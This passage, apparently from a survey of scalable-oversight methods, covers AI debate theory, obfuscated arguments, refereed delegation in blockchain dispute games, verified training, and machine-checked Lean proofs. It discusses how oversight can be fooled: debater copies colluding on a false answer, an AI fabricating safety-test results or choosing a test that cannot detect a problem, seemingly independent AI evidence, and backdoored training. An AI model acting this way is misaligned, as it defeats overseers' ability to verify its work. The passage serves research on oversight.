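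| Robust, with later questions depending on earlier answers | limited computing power | 2/ε |
| Any computation, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | limited computing power | 1 |

These protocols assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. If people disagreed at random with an honest list 1% of the time, an honest Alice would pass 200 questions only about 13% of the time, no more often than a liar whose list is just over 1% false. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people, and they leave experiments to determine which real oversight tasks are robust. The contract that passes only if people approve all of its 1,000 passages is not robust, because one changed answer reverses the result. ε must therefore be below 1/1,000, and the judge would have to ask more than 2,000 questions about 1,000 passages.

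The polynomial case needs one question because the judge tests the oracle at a single random number, much as the verifier did with *x* = 5. A database can serve as such an oracle once somebody extends it to a polynomial that gives the right entry at every address. Computing the polynomial's value at a random number generally takes the entire database, so the judge needs a trusted party to do it. A trusted party could not do the same for a person's judgment, which has no such value to compute.

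Neither method covers every computation. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no short proof system of this kind can handle all computations that consult a random oracle, a black box whose answers follow no pattern. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages or the prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues give the intuition that when a computation's output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Cryptographers have built such proof systems for some other oracles (IACR, 2024). Human answers are not random, so the theorem does not rule out methods that exploit whatever pattern they have, but nobody has described that pattern precisely enough to use.

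### Flaws that neither debater can find

With two debaters, one may know that the other has made a false claim but be unable to find it. This could not happen in the prime-counting debate, because Bob could count the primes and tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it does happen. The debaters are asked whether the product of two large random primes is prime. Alice says it is, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so one of Alice's claims must be false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and the security of widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do that efficiently.

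For a number of 2,048 bits, the smaller factor has about 1,024 bits, so halving the range down to a single candidate takes about 1,024 rounds. If Bob has to guess each time, the chance of ending on the factor is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which also arose unplanned in the physics debates of Barnes and colleagues. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares it to reviewing code that puts an entire task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its writer may not know where they are.

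Replacing the human judge with a machine does not help in the factoring debate. The leaf claim is that a particular number does not divide the product, and a program can check that with a single division. Bob loses because the debate ends on the wrong leaf, which the machine correctly verifies as true.

Letting Bob offer a separate proof instead of searching Alice's argument does help. For example, Bob can prove that 91, which is 7 × 13, is not prime without finding those factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91, but it leaves 64. Bob can give a similar certificate for a typical product of two large primes, and a machine can check it in moments. Alice has no valid proof of the opposite. Requiring each side to submit a complete machine-checkable proof would therefore end this debate at once, but the rule only works if somebody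 can produce such a proof.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Where no complete proof is available, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prover-estimator debate. Alice still splits a claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues with that claim, and a person judges the final one.

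Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the truth and on whether she named the right direction. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. She therefore gains nothing on average from a flaw that neither debater can find.

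The main theorem extends this to any strategy of Alice's. For each one, some Bob can give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth on average, with computing effort that depends on Alice's. The effort grows quickly with the number of smaller claims, *q*, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false. The theorem's bound contains the factor *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>. For nine claims this is about 1.2 billion, and for 99 claims the power of two alone has 90 digits. The proof constructs Bob using a method that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the problem of finding assumptions under which a faster construction would work.

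An honest Alice wins only if the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a small probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. The first version of the proof, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly. Three of its authors found the error and corrected the theorem in July 2026.

To see why stability is needed, suppose Alice has a correct proof of 1,000 steps. Bob lies and says the conclusion has no chance of being true. When asked about the steps, he says that exactly one is wrong and nobody can tell which, so each has a 99.9% chance of being right. These answers are consistent with one another. Alice knows that every step is right but can gain only 0.001 by picking any of them. But an honest Bob should give the same answers about an obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps, so the protocol can't distinguish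 the two cases and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety, because without it an honest Alice may lose but a dishonest one still does not benefit.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objects that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct, and that the protocol does not solve the examples that first exposed the problem. Irving agrees that the theory does not show how often obfuscation will arise in practice, and wants experiments with people to find out. The post does prove that stable arguments exist whenever a conclusion rests on enough independent pieces of evidence. Independence is hard to establish, though, and AISI warns that an AI system could supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source.

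### Measuring how brittle an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures stability with a number that Bob can calculate, called fractional block sensitivity. This is the *ρ* in the previous section's 99-paper example. The definition assigns each smaller claim a weight, so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the claims' weights that meets this condition.

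When Alice counts 66 papers in support, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, because undoing the majority takes at least 17 errors. The sensitivity is therefore 66/17, or about 3.9. (The paper rounds the shares to two-thirds and one-sixth and gets 4.) When Alice counts only 50, any single error is decisive, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. By the same reasoning, a proof of *q* steps that must all be right has a sensitivity of *q*.

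Bob also uses the weights to choose which claim to check, picking each with probability proportional to its weight, and so picks a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Bob doesn't have to know which claims are false or estimate how likely each is to be true. This makes the guarantee stronger than in prover-estimator debate, because it holds for every question instead of on average and Bob's method does not depend on what Alice does. In the three-round case, one run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie, so 293 runs are enough to catch one 99% of the time.

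*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no black-box method can do much better by considering a checker that may ask only a limited number of questions. Some set of answers is large enough to overturn the conclusion, but the checker rarely looks at any of them, so a liar can lie about them with little risk of being caught. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 questions, including those Bob answers privately by predicting what people would say. A debate needs only one real human answer if Alice writes out the whole tree of claims, as in doubly-efficient debate, but the tree quickly becomes too large to write.

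This lower bound does not apply to a proof checker. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could do for human judgment what IP = PSPACE does for programs, because that would require something like reading the code of human judgment.

### Brittle arguments and reliable checkers

Formal proofs are brittle because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a person judges each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, they judge every step correctly only about 0.004% of the time. At 99.99% per step, this rises to about 90%. People therefore do better with arguments that can survive a few mistakes, such as those supported by a clear majority of studies. A proof checker's kernel can check a brittle argument in full because it applies the same rules to every step. The kernel may have a bug, but that risk applies once to the whole proof instead of accumulating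 with each step.

Having several people judge each step reduces errors. If five people judge each of the 1,000 steps and the majority decides, all the verdicts are right about 99% of the time. That takes 5,000 judgments and again assumes independent errors. AISI notes that the biases of human judges are highly correlated, and adding judges does not cancel out a mistake they all tend to make.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to give Lean proofs for mathematical claims and to use prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones. This works best if important claims divide neatly into those supported by precise arguments and those supported by plentiful evidence.

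Formalizing only part of an argument can also make it manageable. Suppose all 1,000 steps must be right, and a machine checks 990 of them. Any lie must then be in the other ten, so the sensitivity for Bob falls from 1,000 to 10. If a person judges each of the ten correctly 99% of the time, all ten verdicts are right about 90% of the time.

Formalization adds a brittle step, because if the claim is translated into the wrong formal statement, everything built on it is worthless. AISI expects most real computations to include at least one unstable point like this, such as working out what a problem means before presenting the evidence. Several people could translate the claim separately, and a machine could try to prove their versions equivalent, but they might all have misread the claim in the same way.

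### Where the difficulty goes

A complete formal proof removes the obfuscation problem for the statement it proves. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because the kernel rejects a proof with a false step wherever the step is. The writer of the giant function would have to prove that it meets its specification, which would be impossible if a bug violated that specification. Requiring a proof also gives Alice a reason to write simpler code, because tangled code is hard to reason about even when it is correct.

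A strict rule can make the honest debater lose. Alice may know that a claim is true but lack the resources to prove it completely. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar drawback because the debaters must write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who must document how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer has raised any objection. A formal proof must also spell out steps that any reader would grant.

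Some knowledge may have no proof that anyone could write. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes mentions translation learned without any paired texts. The system may derive a sentence's meaning from patterns in a vast amount of text, with no short chain of reasons to support it. A proof could confirm that the system's program produced a given translation, but not that the translation is right. To judge that, someone would need to know the language or find other evidence about it.

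## Deployed systems that settle disputes by executing one step

Engineers already run debates, called dispute games, in which a program determines the outcome. Two parties who disagree about the result of a computation narrow the disagreement to a single step, and a referee executes that step. Unlike most debates between AI systems, a dispute game starts from a program that both parties have agreed to run.

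### Two servers and a weak client

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who pays a cloud server to run a long program but cannot tell whether the answer is right. In its solution, called refereed delegation, the client pays at least two servers and assumes that at least one is honest, without needing to know which. If the answers agree, the client accepts them. If they differ, the servers bisect the run to find the first step on which they disagree, and the client executes that step to settle the dispute.

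In the bisection theorem for AI debate, the judge must read the procedure's whole memory in every round. Refereed delegation avoids this with hashes, the short fingerprints that kept Alice from changing her predicted answers in the one-prover protocol. The servers send hashes of their memory, and until the last step the client only compares these hashes.

For that step, the client needs the few pieces of memory that the step uses and proof that they are genuine. The servers therefore compute the hash as a Merkle tree. They hash each small piece of memory, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash is left. A server can prove that a piece belongs to the whole by sending it with one neighbouring hash from each level. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree with 27 levels over pieces of 32 bytes, which covers about 4 gigabytes. If each hash is also 32 bytes, the client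 reads 896 bytes to check one piece.

Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. They tested it on live cloud servers under several settings and found it efficient for both the servers and the client. Ye, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Specular*, point out that the protocol adds no computation when the servers agree, though the client still pays for two runs. The later journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol for computations that split into many parallel parts. The new protocol builds on the algebraic methods of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Unlike the one-round protocols then known for a single server, it is secure even against cheating servers with unlimited computing power.

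### A referee on a blockchain

Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, is a very weak client. Every full node repeats every computation, which makes computing there expensive. Conway and colleagues note that even multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the obvious way would take far more computation than a whole block of transactions is allowed. Rollups therefore do the computing elsewhere and post the transaction data on Ethereum, along with a hash of the resulting state. In an optimistic rollup, a contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, accepts the hash posted by a proposer unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period, often a week. If somebody does, the contract acts as the weak client, and the proposer and challenger act as the servers.

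In *Optimistic and Validity Rollups*, Donno (2022) puts the value held in the two biggest optimistic rollups, Arbitrum and Optimism, at $4.2 billion in September 2022, and describes an early design of Cannon, Optimism's dispute game. The disputed computation is a run of a cut-down version of Ethereum's node software, compiled for a simple type of processor called MIPS. Both sides post hashes of the memory as they bisect the run, until one instruction is left. A smart contract then receives the memory cells that the instruction reads, with proofs that they are genuine, and executes the instruction in a MIPS interpreter of only 400 lines.

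The program also needs outside data, such as earlier blocks. It gets this from a "preimage oracle", which returns the data behind a given hash. Anyone can check the oracle's answer by hashing it and comparing the result with the given hash, unlike an answer from the human oracle in debate theory.

Chains built on Optimism's software now run the dispute game in two stages. According to Base's *Fault Dispute Game*, which documents one such chain's rules, players first make claims about the state of the whole chain after a given block. Once they find the disputed block, they make claims about the state of the virtual processor after a given instruction.

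### Optimism and Arbitrum in 2026

Optimism at first had a challenge period but no dispute game. It relied on two groups of key holders, who could upgrade the system within seven days if they noticed fraud (Blockworks, *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia*). A dispute game opened on the main chain in 2024, and L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, still listed it as the chain's method of validation in mid-2026. Arbitrum's earlier game admitted only approved validators (Arbitrum, *Overview of BoLD*). Its replacement, BoLD, lets anyone take part. It went live in February 2025 (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'*, 2025).

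Reviewers keep finding faults in both systems. Even when the step interpreter is short, the code around it is long. Code4rena's *Arbitrum Foundation* (2024) reports on a public contest, held before BoLD's launch, to audit 3,603 lines of contract code. Contestants found two high-severity and two medium-severity flaws.

Other faults concern the data the referee needs. *Offchain Labs Arbitrum Nitro External DA Security Assessment* (Monica and Iglesias, 2026) reviews Arbitrum's support for data stored outside Ethereum, and the first finding it lists is missing checks in a function that validates the data behind a hash. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that arose when an Ethereum upgrade limited how much computation a single transaction could use. An attacker could then have written a rollup transaction with inputs so large that the result the game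 needed would be missing from the preimage oracle, and the disputed run would have failed. That flaw affected only a test network, but the other flaw in the notice also affected main chains. Optimism rated both as medium and classed them as faults that can make a dispute game end wrongly.

A July 2026 review of Arbitrum by the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) found a more basic problem, which was its only high-severity finding. The code looped over a table of entries in Go, a programming language that does not guarantee the order in which such a loop visits the entries. Two honest validators could therefore run the same program on the same input and get different results, which a dispute game would treat as evidence that one of them was wrong.

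The referee settles ordinary disputes without human judgment, but because of such faults, people can still overrule it. Base's *Bridge Integration* describes a Guardian who can pause withdrawals, reject the outcome of a finished game or switch to another type of game. Payments wait for a set time after each game so that the Guardian can step in. L2BEAT records two such interventions on one chain built with Optimism's software. In December 2025, after a bug in the program that reconstructs the chain from its published data, the chain's operators updated the proof system and settled one disputed state by hand. In September 2026, the Guardian returned the chain to a game that only approved parties may play.

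Cryptographic proofs, the main alternative to dispute games, don't avoid this problem. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports an October 2026 flaw in one widely available proof checker.

### A correct run of the wrong program

Ye and colleagues object to how Optimism and Arbitrum define a correct result. Each system's contract stores a hash of one compiled program and enforces whatever that program does, even where it departs from the written specification. The trusted base therefore includes the program's source code and the compiler as well as the referee. If the program has a bug, honest validators all get the same wrong result, so nobody starts a dispute.

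For example, the shop's faulty sorting program returns 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3. Two honest servers running it will agree on 1, 3, and the client will accept that answer. A third server that uses a correct sorting program will return 1, 3, 3 and lose the dispute, because the referee executes the program that everyone agreed on.

Specular, a rollup built by Ye and colleagues, has a referee that checks each step against the rules of Ethereum's instruction set. Validators can use any software that follows those rules, including programs that separate teams wrote for Ethereum. If one program has a bug, a validator running another can challenge the result and win. Adapting two existing programs required changing only 99 lines of code in one and 148 in the other. The design relies on Ethereum's detailed specification and several independent implementations, which few other programs have. The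 referee must also implement the rules correctly.

Another proposal, from Optimism's community, keeps the compiled programs but uses several. The parties play one game for each program, and a result stands only if enough programs support it. If too few agree, the chain stops until people decide what to do. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that separately written programs often share bugs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

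### Training a neural network under a referee

A client who pays a company to train a neural network may worry that the company will stop early or plant a backdoor. A cryptographic proof could rule this out, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a network of 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes. *Verde* instead uses refereed delegation, in which the client fixes the model, its starting weights, the training data and the settings, and at least two trainers do the same job.

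Verde first finds the training step at which the trainers diverged. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each trainer saves a checkpoint every 400 steps, so 20 in all. If the final results differ, both send the hashes of their checkpoints, and the first mismatch shows which 400 steps contain the divergence. They rerun those steps with a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then rerun the disputed 20 with a checkpoint at every step. This finds the step in three exchanges, while bisection would take about thirteen. Each trainer repeats 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. Storing 20 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes.

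Executing a whole training step could still be too much for the referee, who would have to load the entire model. Verde therefore divides the step into an ordered series of operators, such as matrix multiplications. The trainers hash each operator's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operator where their records differ. If they disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's model. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks which version matches the state that both trainers had accepted. The referee has to execute the operator only if the trainers report different outputs for the same inputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

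The trainers also cannot change their account of a step between the two phases. Each checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from the operator records, so the records must match the hash the trainer has already sent.

### Getting the same answer on different hardware

Optimism's and Arbitrum's virtual processors leave out floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions and very large numbers. Neural networks depend on it, and its results can change with the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum rounds to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and different GPU models add them in different orders, so two honest trainers can end up with different weights.

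Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, but always adds up the terms within an entry in the same sequence. This leaves part of the GPU idle. They measured the extra running time against standard software:

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
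| Llama-1B, training | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), training | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| Llama-8B, producing output | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

With two trainers, training Llama-1B takes about 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run on the A100, and about 9.5 times as much on the T4. A cryptographic proof would take far more. But the library works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer, whereas developers usually train large models on many GPUs and often with shorter numbers. Arun and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

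Conway and colleagues' opML runs trained models and uses a blockchain contract to settle disputes about the results. Like Optimism, it narrows the dispute to one instruction of a virtual processor. The developers compile the same source code twice, once for fast execution on ordinary hardware and once for the virtual processor, which the parties need only in a dispute. To make the two versions agree, opML replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which have a set number of digits after the point, and uses software that handles any remaining floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine. Fixed-point numbers can make the model slightly less accurate.

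The virtual processor can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, but the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA needs about 26 gigabytes. opML therefore splits the dispute game into several phases. The parties do most of the work of narrowing the dispute on their own machines at near-normal speed, and load data into the virtual processor only as they need it. Conway and colleagues report that an ordinary PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU can handle this model. Verde's referee handles large operators more easily but needs floating-point arithmetic, which Ethereum's contracts do not offer.

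### Who bothers to check

All these systems need an honest party who looks for errors. In opML, as in rollups, both sides put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs. If this deters cheating, nobody posts a false result, so a validator who checks every result pays for the computing and never wins a deposit. Conway and colleagues call this the verifier dilemma.

*Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that a validator can also earn very little by catching a false result. The winner of a dispute receives α*D*<sub>P</sub> + *D*<sub>g</sub>, where *D*<sub>P</sub> is the proposer's deposit, α is the share of that deposit that goes to the winner, and *D*<sub>g</sub> is a smaller sum that each side stakes on the game. A dishonest proposer can secretly control a validator and, when an honest challenger appears, have that validator bring its own challenge and win first. The contract still rejects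 the false result, but the reward goes back to the proposer, who loses only (1 − α)*D*<sub>P</sub>.

If the deposit is 100 and α is 1, lying costs the proposer nothing apart from fees. Lee notes that most rollups pay out nearly all of the deposit, while Arbitrum's documentation guarantees the winner only 1%, though its governing body can award more. At 1%, the same trick costs the proposer 99, but an honest challenger is guaranteed only 1 plus the stake. A high reward attracts honest challengers but also makes the trick cheaper.

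Even without a validator of their own, proposers can recover most of the money by auctioning the right to win first. Suppose the reward is 100, and four validators value it at random amounts between 98 and 100. The highest bidder wins and pays the proposer the second-highest bid, which averages 99.2. The winner keeps about 0.4, minus the cost of taking part. Lee treats bidding as worthwhile whenever it costs less than 0.4, but each bidder wins only one time in four, so the average gain is 0.1 before that cost. The auction would therefore attract fewer bidders than Lee's condition implies, though the proposer would still recover most of the deposit with only two bidders. Lee suggests holding rewards in escrow and making challengers commit to a challenge before they reveal it.

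Time limits create another weakness. In Cannon, a party that stops responding loses, since otherwise a liar could stall forever. An attacker can therefore win without defending a single step by keeping an honest challenger's messages off the blockchain until the deadline. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* discusses how long the challenge period must be to make this impractical. L2BEAT requires at least seven days for its middle safety rating, but the post says people dispute where this number comes from. A longer period is safer but makes users wait longer for their money.

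A challenger also needs the input data. Donno explains that if an operator posts only a hash and withholds the transactions, nobody can show what is wrong with the result. Optimistic rollups therefore publish the data on Ethereum, which is one of their main costs.

### What AI debate can borrow

Hashes could be useful in AI debate. If Alice hashes her whole argument before Bob chooses which point to attack, she cannot rewrite the other points to suit his choice. Cross-examination also prevents this, but it requires questioning separate copies of Alice, while hashing needs only one. However, hashing fixes only the wording of an argument. The dishonest debater who claimed two primes "between 5 and 10" could have hashed that phrase and later chosen whichever reading was more convenient.

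Debates that end in a test need reproducible runs, just as dispute games do. A test may pass for Alice and fail for Bob because it depends on the time of day, a random number or the version of a library. The debaters would then disagree honestly, and rerunning the test might not settle the dispute. To avoid this, they would have to fix the whole environment in advance, as Verde's client fixes the data and settings.

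These economic problems apply only partly to AI debate. A developer who trains debaters can make both take part and can reward the winner without deposits or fees. Lee's proposer is still a warning, because debaters are often copies of one model. A zero-sum game makes them opponents only as long as each tries to win. If both cooperate on a false answer, there may be no dispute to judge. Verde has the same limit, because its referee still accepts one of the false results if every trainer is dishonest.

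AI debate mostly lacks an agreed program. Suppose the AI system in Buhl and colleagues' safety case reports that a safety test found no problems. If it invented the result, an opponent can rerun the test, and a dispute game can settle which of them ran the code correctly. If it chose a test that could never have found the problem, both debaters will get the same clean result when they run it. The opponent then has to argue that this was the wrong test, which a referee can't settle by executing a step.

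## Mathematical proofs accepted because a machine checked them

Mathematicians have an agreed program for judging the final claim, which most AI debates lack. For some famous problems, they also have an agreed formal statement. In November 2026, these were enough for the people who maintain Lean and its main library to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person had read in full.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI, Claude, announced a proof. There was no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean source code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

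A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared, expert-reviewed library of mathematics. The certificate applies four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof.

| Criterion | How the proof met it | Who or what decided |
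|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | The statement was already in Mathlib | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result | Machine |
| The code proves that statement | Two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Machine, using a short file that people supplied |
| The proof is valid | Several proof checkers accepted it | Machine |

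### The part that rested on experts

Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines. In words, if *s* is a complex number with ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Two details look odd to a mathematician who doesn't know Lean. The "+ 1" is there because natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and the excluded zeros should start at −2. The statement also excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

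Details like these can make a statement wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This version is false because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be 0, yet it looks right and Lean compiles it. Nobody could prove it, so people would soon notice the mistake. But a mistake that made the statement too easy could go unnoticed, because Lean would then accept a proof of it.

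*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions behind it sixteen months before the proof. The same project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result that a badly wrong definition would probably have blocked. In December 2025, Elliot Glazer judged that people had already thoroughly scrutinized the Riemann statement, in a forum discussion that Rute had opened (*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, 2025). Alpöge and Claude therefore had no say in the wording of what they had to prove, but in a debate, one of the debaters would often have to write the formal statement and would want wording that helped them win.

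### Compiling the code and matching the statement

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules, or files of code, compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. This check needs no judgment, but it can need a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to look at its earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's machine ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

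Code that compiles may still prove something other than the advertised theorem. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for ruling this out. It works in five steps:

1. Somebody the judge trusts writes a challenge file. It contains the formal statement, with a placeholder where the proof should go.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted solution in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because compiling Lean code can also run other programs that its author has included.
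3. It exports both files as plain data, which later steps can read without running any of the author's code.
4. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both exports.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to one or more kernels.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean users wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. The theorem in Alpöge's code matched this file in both Comparator and a second, independent tool. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files behind the proof with the official copies, byte for byte, and found no difference.

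Comparator can guarantee this only if the challenge is a complete statement. Suppose the challenge leaves a blank for "true" or "false" and asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to what fills it. A solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove. Lean's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every answer to a challenge with a blank. Debate avoids this trick if each debater must commit to an answer at the start, but a question such as "What is the largest number with this property?" would still allow evasive answers.

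### Several checkers and three axioms

By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland had results from most of the available kernels.

| Kernel | How it relates to the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Comes with Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent, written in the language Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel closely, but written in Lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
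| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a formal proof that it is consistent | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | The version shipped with Lean did not support one definition in the proof |

The shipped version of con-leche had the same limitation as con-ron, so Sutherland used a newer version. The Lean and Mathlib communities list con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof by the next day. Two of the five kernels closely follow another one, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate designs would be.

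The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. Mathlib uses all three throughout, so anyone who rejected them would also have to reject much of the library.

Claude contributed to the proof and also wrote con-leche, under human supervision. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, both ran their checks with Anthropic's Claude Code. Someone who distrusts Claude can still repeat the checks without it, because the exported proof is public and Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently. Checking the proof with Comparator takes a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

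### Two lines against 17 million

Experts vouched for a two-line statement that uses terms such as "zeta function", whose definitions depend on many others. Comparing those two lines with the 17 million lines of proof that machines checked therefore exaggerates the contrast. Sutherland's exported files allow a fairer comparison. The challenge file covers five theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. With everything those statements depend on, it has 51,692 declarations (single definitions, theorems or axioms), compared with 1,468,418 in the proof. That is about 3.5% of the declarations, or 0.6% of the data (351 megabytes out of 61.6 gigabytes). Experts had reviewed this part when it entered Mathlib, so it took no extra time in November. Without that earlier work, somebody would have had to check those definitions before trusting the result.

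The division of labour also meant that no expert had to recheck the formal statements when the proof changed, because the statements stayed the same. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 794 modules compiled and that six kernels, one of them a hardened build of the official kernel, accepted the proof the next day.

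Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, from 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses, for which it relies on the Lean code instead of proving them outright. A person who had to judge the proof by reading it would still have been unable to reach a verdict, although the kernels had checked it within hours.

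### When the kernel is wrong

Such trust in kernels would have looked less secure four months earlier, in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The false proof got past both Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. With help from OpenAI, they then used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the kernel, and fixed the several it found.

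Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Storing complete proofs for rechecking uses a lot of memory, and he compares it to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. de Moura answers that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, one of which a current version of nanoda no longer had. nanoda also caught all the further mistakes the AI search found. These were deliberate tests, so they aren't quite the example Paulson asks for, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

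Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean would come with four extra kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. An online collection for testing Lean kernels now includes 36 of them. Another response was to prove that a checker works. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner developed con-leche through a series of experiments he began while on leave that summer.

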